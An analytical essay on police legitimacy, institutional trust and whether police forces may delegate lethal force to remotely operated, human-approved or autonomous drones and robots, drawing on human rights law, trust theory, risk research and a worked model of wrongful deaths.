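# Police legitimacy, institutional trust and the delegation of lethal force to machines

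## What it means to give a police machine lethal force

Most countries allow police officers to kill in narrow circumstances, a permission they give to almost no one else except soldiers. Drones and ground robots that can carry weapons raise the question of how far a police force may let a machine make the decision to kill. One disputed claim is that the danger lies less in the machine than in the institution that deploys it, so a trustworthy police force could safely hold a weapon that an untrustworthy one could not.

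Police already kill many people with ordinary weapons. Heyns (2014), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, cited an estimate that law enforcement officials killed 21,000 people, lawfully or unlawfully, in 2011, about one in 25 of all violent deaths that year.

Suppose a manufacturer offers the same explosive-armed drone to two police forces. One force answers to an outside body that can seize recordings, question officers and publish its findings. The other investigates itself, and a statute shields its officers from prosecution if they acted in good faith. Many people would rather sell to the supervised force, but it is harder to say why. The unsupervised force might fly the drone more often, use it against the wrong people or hide the results. Or the drone might be just as dangerous in both cities, and supervision might only help the public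 to forgive the deaths. It may also be that neither force should have the drone.

### Three degrees of delegation

A decision to use lethal force contains several smaller ones. Somebody sends a weapon to a place. Somebody picks out a person there, judges that this person is about to kill or badly hurt someone, concludes that nothing milder will work, and fires. Until the last moment, somebody can also hold back if the person drops the gun or turns out to be holding a phone. Machines differ in how many of these steps they leave to people.

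With a *remotely operated machine*, a human at a distance commands every use of force. An officer at the scene may legally shoot to save their own life, but a remote operator is in no danger, so only a threat to somebody else can justify the shot. The operator also sees the scene through a camera and may find it harder to talk to the person in front of the machine.

With a *human-approved machine*, software scans the scene, marks a person as a threat and proposes an action, which a human must approve before the machine acts. The human makes the final decision but no longer chooses where to look, and starts from the software's suggestion. How well this approval works as a check depends on the operator's time and information. An operator with a clear view and most of a minute can refuse, but one who has two seconds and sees a coloured box around a blurred figure has very little basis for a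 decision.

An *autonomous machine* selects a person and applies force without a human decision about that person. Brehm (2017), in *Defending the Boundary*, a legal study for the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights, describes the basic idea as a weapon that, once activated, would detect, select and attack targets with no further human intervention. People still write the criteria, choose the area and switch the machine on, but they make those decisions about kinds of people and situations, before the machine detects a particular person.

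In borderline cases, whether a machine is remotely operated or autonomous depends on who decides to use force. A drone that flies itself to an address but fires only on a pilot's command is remotely operated. A machine that announces a target and fires after ten seconds unless the operator objects is autonomous, because it can kill someone without a human having made any decision about that person.

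As far as the public record shows, by late 2026 police had used lethal force only through machines that people operated remotely. Dallas police killed a sniper with a bomb-carrying robot in 2016, as Har and Lauer (2022) recalled in *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’*. In Haiti, Human Rights Watch counted at least 1,243 people killed between March 2025 and January 2026 by drones that security forces and private contractors operated, the Associated Press reported. Because contractors took part, this was not solely a police operation. The drones were small quadcopters carrying explosives, according to JURIST's *Drone strikes put Haiti civilians at risk, rights group says*.

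Police drones in the United States are mostly flying cameras. Techdirt's *Hundreds Of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across The Country* (2026) reported that hundreds of police departments had cleared a necessary hurdle towards programmes that send a drone to an emergency call. But armed drones are coming closer to use. In June 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that has campaigned against armed police robots since 2021, drew attention to a company called Campus Guardian Angel, which planned autumn trials of drones in schools in Georgia and Florida. The drones would swarm and crash into an attacker, and could shoot irritants. They would be less-lethal weapons, which are designed not to kill but sometimes do, and a school trial is not police use.

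The same EFF article quotes the head of Skydio, a large supplier of police drones, regretting earlier statements that had led people to think the company would stop the military from arming its products. He was speaking only about the military, and EFF infers that the same could apply to police. The worry is reasonable because, as EFF argues, company policy currently does more than legislation to determine whether American police arm their drones. Guariglia (2026), in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, also for EFF, wrote in November that no laws protect residents from police use of armed drones and robots. The June article's claim that there is no "substantial regulation" is safer, since the same article notes that a 2022 San Francisco policy bars police from using deadly force through robots.

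### What the law allows police to do

Police use of any of these machines falls under an international standard that predates them. Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids the arbitrary taking of life. Two United Nations documents set out what that means for police: the Code of Conduct for Law Enforcement Officials of 1979 and the Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms of 1990. Neither is a treaty, but lawyers widely treat both as authoritative. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, drew them together in his 2014 report to the Human Rights Council and compared them with the legislation of 146 countries. On his account, a killing is arbitrary if it fails any one of a set of tests, and the state has to show that it passed them all.

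The first requirement, legality, is that a published domestic law authorises the force and itself meets international standards. Necessity then requires that the officer could not have avoided potentially lethal force, used no more of it than the aim required, and faced a threat at that moment. Heyns puts the time limit at "a matter of seconds, not hours".

Proportionality can rule out force that necessity would permit. Heyns pictures necessity as a ladder of rising force, and proportionality as the scale that determines how high an officer may climb. If only a bullet will stop a fleeing thief, shooting is necessary for the arrest, but the officer still may not shoot, because neither property nor an arrest can outweigh a life. This is the core of Principle 9 of the Basic Principles, which allows officers to use firearms only against very grave dangers, such as an imminent threat of death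 or serious injury, and to kill intentionally only when that is strictly unavoidable to protect life. Heyns reads the principle as covering every weapon that is designed to be lethal and likely to be so, including bombs and drone missiles, and he classes their use as intentional lethal force. If he is right, the strictest test always applies to using the explosive drone in the manufacturer's catalogue, because nobody can fire it just to wound.

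Precaution concerns what happens before force is used. In *McCann and Others v the United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights considered soldiers who had killed suspected terrorists in the honest but mistaken belief that the suspects were about to set off a bomb. The court found a violation of the right to life in how the authorities had controlled and organised the operation, not in the shooting itself. As more of an officer's decisions pass to a machine, more of the remaining human decisions are made in advance, by planners, buyers and programmers. With an autonomous machine, there is hardly any other human conduct left to judge.

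The standard also requires the state to investigate a killing properly afterwards. A state that fails to do so violates the right to life, even if the shot itself was justified. Part of the difference between the two forces in the example is therefore already a legal one. Heyns regards independent outside oversight of the police as best practice, but adds that an oversight body achieves little unless it has powers, resources, independence and political support.

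Many national laws fall well short of these standards. Heyns found statutes that permit whatever means are "necessary" for an arrest, whether or not the suspect is dangerous, and others that allow lethal force to protect property. Some grant officers immunity, sometimes only if they acted in good faith. United States law applies its own constitutional test of reasonableness. A police force can therefore obey its domestic law and still kill people arbitrarily by international standards.

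Soldiers in war work under different rules. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, lets a soldier attack an enemy fighter because that person belongs to the enemy's forces, even if the fighter is asleep or driving away from the front. In war, proportionality also means comparing the expected harm to civilians with the military advantage, without counting the enemy fighter's own life, whereas in policing the suspect's life is the main consideration.

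Brehm calls the wartime permission "categorical" targeting and argues that it leaves some room for lawful autonomous weapons, because a programmer can write a category into software. Human rights law instead requires police to justify force by the circumstances of the particular person. Brehm concludes that this requirement leaves "extremely limited" room for autonomous weapons, and that humans must be continuously and personally engaged in every use of force outside the conduct of hostilities. This is an interpretation of general rules. When Brehm wrote in 2017, no rule of international law specifically restricted autonomy in weapons, and Guariglia reports that experts at recent United Nations talks still warned that few regulations exist.

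Human control does not guarantee that a killing meets the standard for police use of lethal force. People operated the drones in Haiti, yet Futurism's *Old Blackwater* reports that Human Rights Watch saw no evidence of attacks on anyone who posed an immediate threat to civilian lives, although some of the targets were armed. If that is correct, and if the rules for police apply there rather than the rules for war, the strikes did not meet the requirement that a threat be imminent.

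### Legitimacy, trust and risk

The claim that trustworthy institutions make armed machines safer depends on several words that can each describe either what the public thinks or what is true.

*Perceived legitimacy* is the public's belief that the police are entitled to their power and that people ought to obey them. The idea goes back to the German sociologist Max Weber, who considered a system of rule legitimate when the people living under it believed it was valid, whether because of tradition, devotion to a leader or faith in legal rules. The American psychologist Tom Tyler measured this belief in a survey of 1,575 Chicago residents for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). He asked, among other things, how far they felt obliged to obey the police and the courts, and found that those who saw the authorities as legitimate reported breaking the law less. He attributed much of this perceived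 legitimacy to procedural justice, which means that the authorities listen to people, respect them, treat them neutrally and act for honest reasons.

*Normative legitimacy* is whether the police are entitled to their power by moral or legal standards. The British political theorist David Beetham argued in *The Legitimation of Power* (1991) that Weber had reduced legitimacy to a belief about legitimacy, so that a government could acquire it through good enough propaganda. Beetham instead judged legitimacy by whether power follows rules, whether rulers and ruled can justify those rules from beliefs they share, and whether the ruled express consent through their actions. These tests still depend on what a given society believes, so they are only a step towards a moral standard independent of opinion.

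In *Beyond Procedural Justice* (2012), the criminologists Anthony Bottoms and Justice Tankebe drew on Beetham's work to describe legitimacy as a continuing dialogue in which the police claim authority, the public responds, and the police revise their claim. Officers' own confidence in their right to command is also part of legitimacy. The account concerns human officers, but it suggests that delegating lethal force to a machine might weaken this dialogue. Someone who shouts back at an officer may change what the officer does next, but it is unclear who would be listening on behalf of an autonomous machine.

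*Trust* is the willingness to be vulnerable to an institution in the expectation that it will act well, and *trustworthiness* is whether the institution has the competence, motives and constraints to justify that trust. The philosopher Onora O'Neill centred her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, on the difference between the two. She was sceptical of the general wish to restore trust, because people who trust the untrustworthy can get hurt. She argued that people need to place trust well, which requires evidence they can check.

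In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), the American political theorist Russell Hardin argued that we have reason to trust people when it is in their own interest to take our interests seriously, typically because they want the relationship to last. This kind of trust always concerns a particular matter, so a resident might trust the police to look for a stolen car but not trust them with an armed drone. Hardin also doubted that ordinary citizens know enough about officials to trust them in this sense.

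Counting constraints as part of trustworthiness is a choice that some philosophers would resist, since a force that behaves well only because an inspector is watching looks reliable rather than trustworthy. The distinction may not matter much to someone standing under the drone. If constraints do count, better rules can make a force more trustworthy, so part of the disagreement between those who trust good institutions and those who want binding law is over how to define trustworthiness.

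*Accepted risk* is the risk that people tolerate in practice, while *acceptable risk* is the risk that somebody may justifiably impose on them. In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr proposed inferring acceptable risk from accepted risk, on the theory that a society reaches a reasonable balance over time between the dangers and benefits of its technologies. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues tested this in 1978 by asking people about 30 activities and technologies. For many of them, respondents thought the current level of risk was too high, even though people had been living with it.

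Fischhoff and colleagues argued in *Acceptable Risk* (1981) that, strictly speaking, people accept options rather than risks. They accept an option, with its risks and benefits, because the other options look worse. Whether the risk of an armed drone is acceptable therefore depends on the alternatives. It may be acceptable compared with sending officers through a door towards a gunman, but unacceptable compared with waiting outside for another three hours.

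Paul Slovic, one of Fischhoff's co-authors, observed in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993) that people dread nuclear power and industrial chemicals but take X-rays and medicines calmly. He attributed much of the difference to trust in those who manage them, and argued that trust is far easier to destroy than to build. In the case of the two police forces, a popular force might win public consent for the drone without making it any safer, while a careful force with a bad history might fail to win consent for a drone it would use well. Surveys of trust and approval bear directly on what risk people will accept, but they bear on what risk is acceptable only if public trust tracks how the police really behave, which is a separate empirical question.

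### Three readings of "determine"

The claim that the trustworthiness of a police force *determines* the acceptable risk of arming its machines could mean any of three things, and evidence against one may not count against the others. Let *T* be the trustworthiness of the force, *M* the error rate of the machine, *r* the actual risk that the machine wrongly kills someone, and *R* the highest risk that would be justified. Deploying the machine is acceptable when *r* is no greater than *R*.

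A police force's trustworthiness can matter to both *r* and *R*. A poorly supervised force may raise *r* by flying the drone more often or sending it after people it should not be pursuing, and research on police behavior can show whether that happens. Whether a better force is entitled to a higher *R* is a moral question that data on shootings cannot settle. Writers who say that the institution "sets the risk" often do not specify whether they mean *r* or *R*.

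The strongest version of the claim, that the acceptable risk *R* depends only on trustworthiness *T*, is hard to believe. A police force may justifiably run a larger risk to stop a man who is shooting hostages than to end a standoff with a man alone in his flat, even though its trustworthiness is the same in both cases. A defender could limit the claim to comparisons within one kind of emergency, but then *R* also depends on the kind of emergency.

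A more cautious version makes trustworthiness a necessary condition. Below some threshold of *T*, the acceptable risk is zero, and the unsupervised force may not have the drone however accurate it is. Above the threshold, accuracy, benefits and alternatives all count. This version has difficulty with a brutal force that already shoots many people and might shoot fewer with the drone. Anyone who holds to the threshold must either forbid a weapon that would save lives or explain why nobody should believe the forecast that it would. There is often good reason to doubt the forecast, since it usually comes from the force itself.

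Trustworthiness may instead be one factor among several, with no threshold, so that strong supervision can make up for some weakness elsewhere. Almost everyone could agree to that, except those who think no police force should delegate killing to a machine, for whom *R* is zero whatever the value of *T*.

The popular form of the claim, that the risk depends *less* on the machine than on the institution, is a version of this last reading that gives the institution heavy weight. It is less clear than it seems, because how much each factor matters depends on how much it varies. The example of the two police forces holds the drone constant, so only the institution can make a difference. If one force were instead choosing between a drone that misidentifies one person in ten and a drone that misidentifies one in ten thousand, only the machine would seem to matter.

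## The view that the institution sets the risk

Much of the danger of an armed drone depends on decisions a police force makes before anyone launches it. The force writes the rules on when to fly, trains the operators, adjusts the software and decides what happens after a mistake. People who hold that the institution sets the risk base their view on these decisions. Their claim is mainly about *r*, the actual risk that a machine wrongly kills someone, though some also say which institutions should have the machine at all.

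### How the same machine becomes more or less dangerous

The simplest argument for this view is that the institution decides how often the machines are used. A force that flies a drone 400 times a year has more chances to kill the wrong person than a force that flies it 20 times, and police may be tempted to fly often. Patrick Lin, a technology ethicist quoted in Stanford CIS's *The Future of Police Robots Began Last Year*, argues that people do more of anything once it has fewer downsides for them, and a robot spares officers the risk of injury. The legal scholar Ryan Calo said of the Dallas bombing that the time to get nervous would be when such force became routine. The Future of Life Institute, which repeated Calo's remark, also noted that officers who believe they are in danger can panic and kill without good reason. An operator at a safe distance has less cause to panic. Remote machines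 might therefore kill fewer people per use but more people overall if the force uses them often enough.

Rules can greatly change how often police use a tool. Detroit police ran roughly 100 facial recognition searches in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, according to BridgeDetroit. The department attributes the fall to stricter rules it adopted in August 2024, under a settlement with a man whom officers had arrested after a false match. A search is far less dangerous than a weapon, though, and the department tightened its rules only after he sued.

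The force also decides whom to look for, and a longer watchlist produces more false matches from the same software. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, a British government laboratory, tested the live facial recognition software that two police forces used. Computer Weekly reported that, at one setting, the software would falsely match one passer-by in 6,000 against a watchlist of 10,000 faces. In another configuration with a shorter list, it would falsely match one in 60,000.

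An institution's training and habits matter once the machine is in use. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed its crew. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes how the system mistook the jet for a missile, the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft failed, and a human operator approved the shot. Army investigators criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question". In the terms this report uses for police, the Patriot was a human-approved machine at the time, but the institution had taught its operator to give that approval. Heather Roff, who studies the ethics of military technology, told the Carnegie Council that an organisation whose culture is unprepared will not use even the best autonomous "widget" as its designers expect.

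Finally, an institution decides whether to face its mistakes. After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at around one in 100, while managers put it at around one in 100,000. Managers who believe the lower figure will fly more often and fix less. Scharre contrasts this with the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which began after the loss of USS *Thresher* in 1963. The Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat since 1915. In the next 40 years it lost one, which the programme had not certified. Better technology may explain some of the improvement, but Scharre notes that Soviet and Russian submarines had a far higher accident rate. He also doubts that many organisations could copy the programme, and thinks that accidents with complex autonomous weapons are inevitable over a long enough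 period. His evidence supports the claim that institutions change the risk, but gives less support to the hope that a good institution can remove it.

### Williams and Haring's argument for refusal

Two American roboticists, Williams and Haring (2023), draw the most restrictive conclusion from this view. In *No Justice, No Robots*, they argue that people who build robots should not work with American police. They focus on the trust of roboticists rather than of residents who might face the robot, and their examples are machines that people operate.

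Williams and Haring take their definition of trust from a 2019 lecture by the philosopher David Danks. Trust is *appropriately grounded* when someone is willing to be vulnerable to another party because they justifiably believe that this party has "suitable dispositions", meaning roughly that it tends to act in the right ways. Distrust can rest on a justified belief that the dispositions are bad, or merely on the lack of a justified belief that they are good. The burden of proof therefore falls on the police, so a roboticist with no evidence either way should decline to help.

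The definition requires a justified belief, which may still be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar distinction about trust, which is well-grounded only if the trusted party is trustworthy but can be justified even if that party is not. A roboticist who relied in good faith on a falsified inspection report could meet Danks's standard without the residents being any safer.

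Williams and Haring see three dangers for a roboticist who works with the police. The police may misuse the robot. The collaboration may lend respectability to a bad actor, as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did for Jeffrey Epstein by taking his money. Students from communities that the police have mistreated may also stay out of robotics. For each danger, the roboticist has to trust an individual, that individual's organisation, and the wider institution it belongs to.

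They illustrate this with an invented roboticist called Rita. Her hospital delivery robot could push patients down the stairs, but she can dismiss the danger because she has no reason to think that her contact Anton, his colleagues or American hospitals want to do that. Then they make Anton a police lieutenant who wants a bomb-disposal robot. Rita now has to ask whether Anton might strap explosives to it, whether others in his department might, and whether another department could get hold of it. If any of the answers is worrying, Anton's good character is not enough. The example captures the institutional view well because Rita is less concerned with what a robot could physically do than with what the people around it are likely to do.

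Williams and Haring's evidence about individuals and departments includes videos of police violence at the 2020 protests, racist posts by officers, and a 2018 case in Bangor, Maine, in which police used a robot to blow up a mentally ill man's home. They also cite figures from the campaign group Campaign Zero on Los Angeles, where complaints ended in the civilian's favour in 5% of all cases, 1% of cases about force and no cases about discrimination. Their evidence about the institution as a whole includes its history, such as the slave patrols of the South and the Texas Rangers, and its present incentives, such as federal money tied to drug arrests. Where police have published no data, Williams and Haring think the gap can itself count as evidence against the police.

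They also do not expect reform to help. In their view, community policing gives the police more money and involves them in more parts of life, while weak accountability makes other reforms hard to enforce. They conclude that roboticists should refuse all collaboration with American police, including on robots for bomb disposal or for interviewing child witnesses, and should campaign to abolish the police. They think other bodies, such as social services, should take over the useful work.

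Williams and Haring go much further than the robot industry has, because they object to the customer even when the robot is unarmed. In 2022, six leading robot makers, including Boston Dynamics, spoke out against putting weapons on their products (Fortune, 2023). That objection would apply to any customer.

The evidence supports some parts of Williams and Haring's conclusion better than others. A low rate of upheld complaints might reflect biased investigations or weak complaints, and the percentage alone is not enough to tell which. A police force's origins are weak evidence about its present conduct unless something has carried the old purpose forward. Williams and Haring identify drug enforcement as the link, but they also say there is no evidence of fundamental change, which relies on where they have already placed the burden of proof. In one of their opening cases, a 2011 drug raid,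 the police force had robots, but human officers shot and killed Jose Guerena.

Their case against bomb-disposal robots also rests heavily on the fear that the robots will make the police seem more respectable, which has little to do with any harm the robots themselves might do. Someone could reject that argument and still agree that a department with a record of unpunished violence should not get an armed drone.

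### When a trustworthy force might delegate

The permissive version of the view holds that a police force that is trustworthy enough may delegate some lethal force to a machine. If an institution's bad dispositions are a reason to refuse delegation, good dispositions may be a reason to allow it. Applying this version requires an account of what makes an institution, as opposed to a person, trustworthy.

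In *Public Trust, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Use of Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, the philosophers Purves and Davis hold that an institution is trustworthy for some purpose if it is competent at it and its procedures and incentives are designed to make its members act as the public relies on them to act. It is trustworthy in the full sense if it also gives people adequate reason to believe both of these things. The Rampart scandal in Los Angeles implicated as many as 70 officers in crimes that included stealing cocaine from evidence lockers, and the police department blamed inadequate supervision in its own inquiry. Purves and Davis argue that this weakness would have made the department less trustworthy even if no officer had ever exploited it.

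On this account, outside inspection can make a force more trustworthy without changing anybody's motives. A supervised force is therefore preferable to one that investigates itself, and the permissive side can check which kind a given force is. Purves and Davis assume that police exist to provide peace, security and justice. They add that if critics are right that American policing serves to control poor people of colour, it would be untrustworthy on their account. So they disagree with Williams and Haring largely about the facts of American policing.

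The permissive side also has to accept some wrongful deaths. Simpson and Müller, writing about robots in war, argue that some malfunctions in a robot's use of lethal force could be permissible because people may sometimes impose risks on others. We accept bridges and medicines that will occasionally kill someone if the risk is low and the benefit justifies it. The argument does not fully apply to police, who must count the suspect's life as well as the bystander's and justify force against each person separately.

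A harder problem for the permissive side is that the machine can change the institution. Purves and Davis mainly argue that opaque algorithms make criminal justice institutions less trustworthy, even when the algorithms are reasonably fair and more accurate than people, because officials can no longer show how they reached a decision. They were discussing software that predicts crime, but the problem is at least as serious for a weapon. If a force cannot explain why its autonomous machine fired on one man and spared another, it no longer meets the condition that it can demonstrate its competence. So a force that was trustworthy enough to have the machine might become less trustworthy by using it. The permissive version is easier to defend for remotely operated machines, because an investigator can at least question the person who gave the command.

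### A worked example

An invented example shows how far the institution could dominate the risk. Suppose two police forces buy the same armed drone. Each year a force deploys it *N* times, and a share *m* of those deployments are misuse, meaning that they fall outside the drone's lawful or authorised purpose. A misuse kills someone with probability *k*, and an authorised use wrongly kills someone with probability *e*. The expected number of wrongful deaths per year is then

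W = N × [m × k + (1 − m) × e]

Suppose *k* is 0.8 and *e* is 0.005 for both forces. Force A, under close supervision, deploys the drone 20 times a year and misuses it in one of every 100 deployments. Force B deploys it 400 times a year and misuses it in one of every five.

| | N | m | Deaths from misuse | Deaths from authorised use | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force A | 20 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
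| Force B | 400 | 0.2 | 64 | 1.6 | 65.6 |

Force A would wrongly kill about one person every four years, and force B more than one a week. Force B's more frequent use accounts for a factor of 20, and its higher share of misuse for a further factor of about 13. If the manufacturer produced a drone that never erred in authorised use, so that *e* was zero, this would prevent 38% of force A's wrongful deaths but only 2.4% of force B's. Adopting force A's rules and supervision would prevent more than 99% of force B's wrongful deaths.

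This is the most persuasive case for the institutional view, but the result depends on the numbers. If the drone were much worse, with an *e* of 0.1, a perfect replacement would remove about 93% of force A's wrongful deaths and a third of force B's. The result also depends on the high value of *k*, which fits a force that misuses drones to attack people, but not one whose operators mostly misuse them to spy on neighbours. No police force has used armed drones long enough for anyone to estimate these quantities. Research on human officers does give a rough idea of how much forces differ, and records of other police tools give one of how often misuse occurs.

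Percentages can also mislead. The perfect drone saves 1.6 lives a year in force B and 0.1 in force A, so a manufacturer that improved only accuracy would prevent more deaths in the worse force.

### Institutions also change the error rate

The police force partly controls *e*, although the formula makes it look like a property of the machine. Facial recognition software gives each possible match a score, and the police choose the threshold above which it alerts them. Essex Police (2026) explains that a higher threshold finds fewer wanted people but reduces the risk of false matches.

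In September 2024 British police chiefs learned that the national system for searching custody photographs was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. They raised the threshold for suggesting a match, which greatly reduced the bias but cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained, and the chiefs reversed the change the following month, according to police documents reported by Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Officers review these matches before acting on them, so a force might well choose a stricter setting for a weapon, but in this case the police gave up a setting that reduced errors because it produced fewer leads.

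A police force can also move deaths from one part of the formula to another by rewriting its own rules. If it authorises drone strikes on fleeing burglars, those strikes no longer count as misuse, so *m* falls, but they are still wrongful by the international standard, so *e* rises. Williams and Haring avoid this problem by defining misuse more broadly, as any harmful purpose that the researchers did not intend. Their definition includes the Dallas bombing, although the police department itself chose to use the robot that way.

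The machine can also influence the institution. A manufacturer could build a drone that will not arm without a code from an outside inspector, or that sends every recording to a court. Either design would lower *m*, which looked like the institution's share of the risk. Saying that the institution and the machine affect each other is therefore safer than assigning each a fixed percentage of the risk.

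### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts deaths but does not account for who is killed. Force A's 0.26 deaths a year could be spread across the city or concentrated in one neighbourhood. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) describes a British workshop in which 30 police officers, community representatives and academics judged 13 police uses of AI, none of them weapons. Participants repeatedly asked whether a tool worked, whether it would bring real benefit, and whether that benefit would reach everyone. For live facial recognition, they considered who was on the watchlist and where police put the cameras, as well as the software's accuracy. The organisers had recruited people who already worked on racial bias, so the workshop does not show what the wider public thinks, but the participants'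 questions would matter more for a drone that can kill.

The calculation also leaves out lives saved. If one authorised use in ten saves a life, force A saves about two people a year and wrongly kills 0.26, while force B saves 32 and wrongly kills almost 66. Force A saves more people than it wrongly kills, but that does not settle whether it should delegate lethal force, since the person wrongly killed may have had nothing to do with the emergency.

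The formula also describes a single year. Suppose that force B investigated every death honestly and halved the number of wrongful deaths each year. Over ten years it would wrongly kill about 131 people, instead of 656 if nothing changed. That is still appalling, but correcting its mistakes would have prevented four-fifths of the deaths. Some forces do stop when they find a problem. Jorgensen and colleagues report that Essex Police paused live facial recognition in March 2026, after a commissioned study found that it performed differently for Black people.

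Lastly, the formula allows at most one death per deployment. Scharre warns that an autonomous weapon may keep attacking the wrong targets until someone stops it or it runs out of ammunition, and that every weapon of the same type may share the fault. The one-death limit hardly matters for a small police drone with one explosive charge, but for a fleet of autonomous machines it could matter more than anything else in the example.

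### Would the argument disarm human officers too?

Critics can object that the institutional view rules out too much. If a police force is too untrustworthy to have an armed drone, it is hard to see why its officers should have guns. Williams and Haring would accept that conclusion, since they want to abolish the police. Disarming officers is also less absurd than the objection implies, since most police officers in Great Britain do not carry guns. But many people who would refuse force B a drone would not disarm its officers, and they need a reason for treating the two differently.

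One reason is that officers carry guns partly to defend themselves, while a remote operator doesn't need a lethal drone for protection. Another is that it is easier to withhold a new weapon than to take away an old one. Williams and Haring argue that robots are specialised machines which police can hardly obtain without roboticists' help, so roboticists' refusal has a real effect. But they make an exception for cheap, general-purpose drones, and that exception is large because it covers weapons like the drones in Haiti, which were small quadcopters carrying explosives.

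The better reply is to compare the drone with what it would replace. If officers in force B would otherwise have wrongly killed 30 people in the incidents where the force would use its drone, the drone adds about 36 deaths a year, and refusing it makes sense even if the officers keep their guns. If they would have killed 80, the drone saves about 14 lives, and low trust in the force no longer counts so clearly against it. The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who thinks distrust alone is enough to forbid a weapon, but not against someone who can show that the drone would make an untrustworthy force more dangerous than it already is, for instance because the force would use it far more often than it now uses guns. Showing this takes evidence about the particular weapon as well as the force.

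### Who counts as "the police"?

A different worry is that "the police" is too broad a category to trust or distrust. The United States has thousands of separate police departments, and the record of the one in Los Angeles is weak evidence about one in a small Vermont town. Trust also varies with the task, as Hardin argued, so a resident might sensibly trust the bomb squad with a robot but not the drugs unit with the same one. Similarly, Scharre regards some communities within the American military, such as submariners, as highly reliable organisations, but not the military as a whole.

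Purves and Davis offer a partial answer. A force's procedures and incentives can be good or bad whatever its officers are like, so it makes sense to judge a department as a whole. That does not yet justify a verdict on American policing in general, which Williams and Haring need because robots built for one department can and do end up in another. They report that the Pentagon's programme for passing surplus equipment to police had supplied 700 robots by 2016. Departments can also use technology that another agency keeps. Detroit's department told BridgeDetroit that it no longer spends money on facial recognition, but it and other approved agencies in Michigan can ask the state police to run a search.

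A city should therefore assess everyone who could realistically end up in command of the machine. If a drone works only with codes held by one well-supervised squad, the city may need to assess only that squad and whoever can give it orders. If neighbouring forces can borrow the drone, the city has to assess them too, because its own force's good record covers only some of the people who might use it.

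## The view that the machine's accuracy sets the risk

Some engineers and manufacturers measure the risk by how often the machine wrongly kills people, compared with how often officers do in the same situations. On this view, a city whose officers often misjudge when to shoot has the most to gain from a machine that makes fewer such mistakes. If the institution sets the risk, by contrast, a city with unreliable officers has strong reasons to refuse them an armed drone.

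### An argument that began with soldiers

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that autonomous robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than human soldiers. They only had to do better than people, who he thought set a low standard, and he did not expect them to be perfect. He cited a 2006 report by the US Surgeon General's Office on troops in Iraq, in which about 10% of soldiers and marines admitted hitting or kicking noncombatants or damaging their property unnecessarily. Fewer than half said they would report a comrade for unethical behaviour.

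For policing, the most important of Arkin's reasons is that a robot has no life to protect. A soldier who waits to be sure of a target may die, whereas a commander can accept losing a robot that holds its fire. Robots also need not get angry or frightened. Arkin thought they could avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information into the story they already believe. He cited it as a likely factor in the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He also expected robots to have better sensors, to combine information faster, and to report violations by the humans beside them.

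Arkin admitted that "daunting problems" remained, including how to make software tell fighters from civilians and how to assign responsibility for a killing. He later limited the proposal to high-intensity wars between states and to specialised missions such as clearing rooms or countering snipers. He argued that a machine on such missions needs only "bounded morality", meaning standards for the situations its designers had in mind. A cornered sniper, as in Dallas, might fit that description, but a traffic stop fits it badly because most drivers are no threat and the meaning of a hand movement may depend on what the officer has just asked for.

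Yet the argument also has most appeal at a traffic stop. In July 2016 Jeronimo Yanez, a Minnesota police officer, shot and killed Philando Castile, a motorist who had just told him he had a gun. Yanez said he thought Castile was reaching for it. Kristian (2020) concedes in *Bad Cop, No Robot* that a robot walking up to the car would not have shot Castile unless programmed to.

The robot could have spared Castile even if it were no better than Yanez at telling a wallet from a gun, because it could have waited until it saw a gun. If Castile had then fired, the police would have lost only equipment. But a remotely operated robot would have had the same advantage. The example is therefore a good argument for removing the officer from danger, but it gives little evidence about whether software should decide when to shoot. To justify giving software that decision, Arkin's supporters also have to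 show that it judges threats better than a human operator who is equally safe.

Kristian raises the case to reject the argument, which she says assumes perfect ethics and execution. This is too strong as a reply to Arkin, who asks only that machines perform better than people. Her other point, that programming can be bad, is harder to dismiss. A police force might program the robot to treat a sudden reach as an attack, and the robot would then apply that rule at every stop. Kristian adds that drivers might be more or less likely to flee or fight when facing a robot. If so, records of how drivers behave with officers would not reliably predict how they would behave with the robot.

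### Rick Smith's version

Rick Smith, who founded the Taser maker Axon, wants to remove officers from danger and also give them weapons that stop people more reliably without killing them. He regards police guns as little more than improved muskets. In *The End of Killing* (2019), he calls killing "a technology problem" and predicts that by 2030 no police officer should have to kill. By 2021 he was also proposing to put Tasers on military robots, according to Defense One's *The Inventor of the Taser and the Body Cam* (2021).

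Smith shares Arkin's doubts about human judgement. In an interview published by Michigan Public (2018), he said that officers may have only "their own perceptions and prejudices" to go on when somebody's life is at stake. But he does not propose handing those decisions to software. When Axon announced a Taser drone in 2022, it promised that an authorised human operator would make every decision to use force, Police Magazine reported. The operator could still choose the wrong person, but the mistake would be less likely to kill. A Taser could still kill, however. Joh (2016) reports in *Policing Police Robots* that police used Tasers in at least 48 incidents in 2015 in which somebody died.

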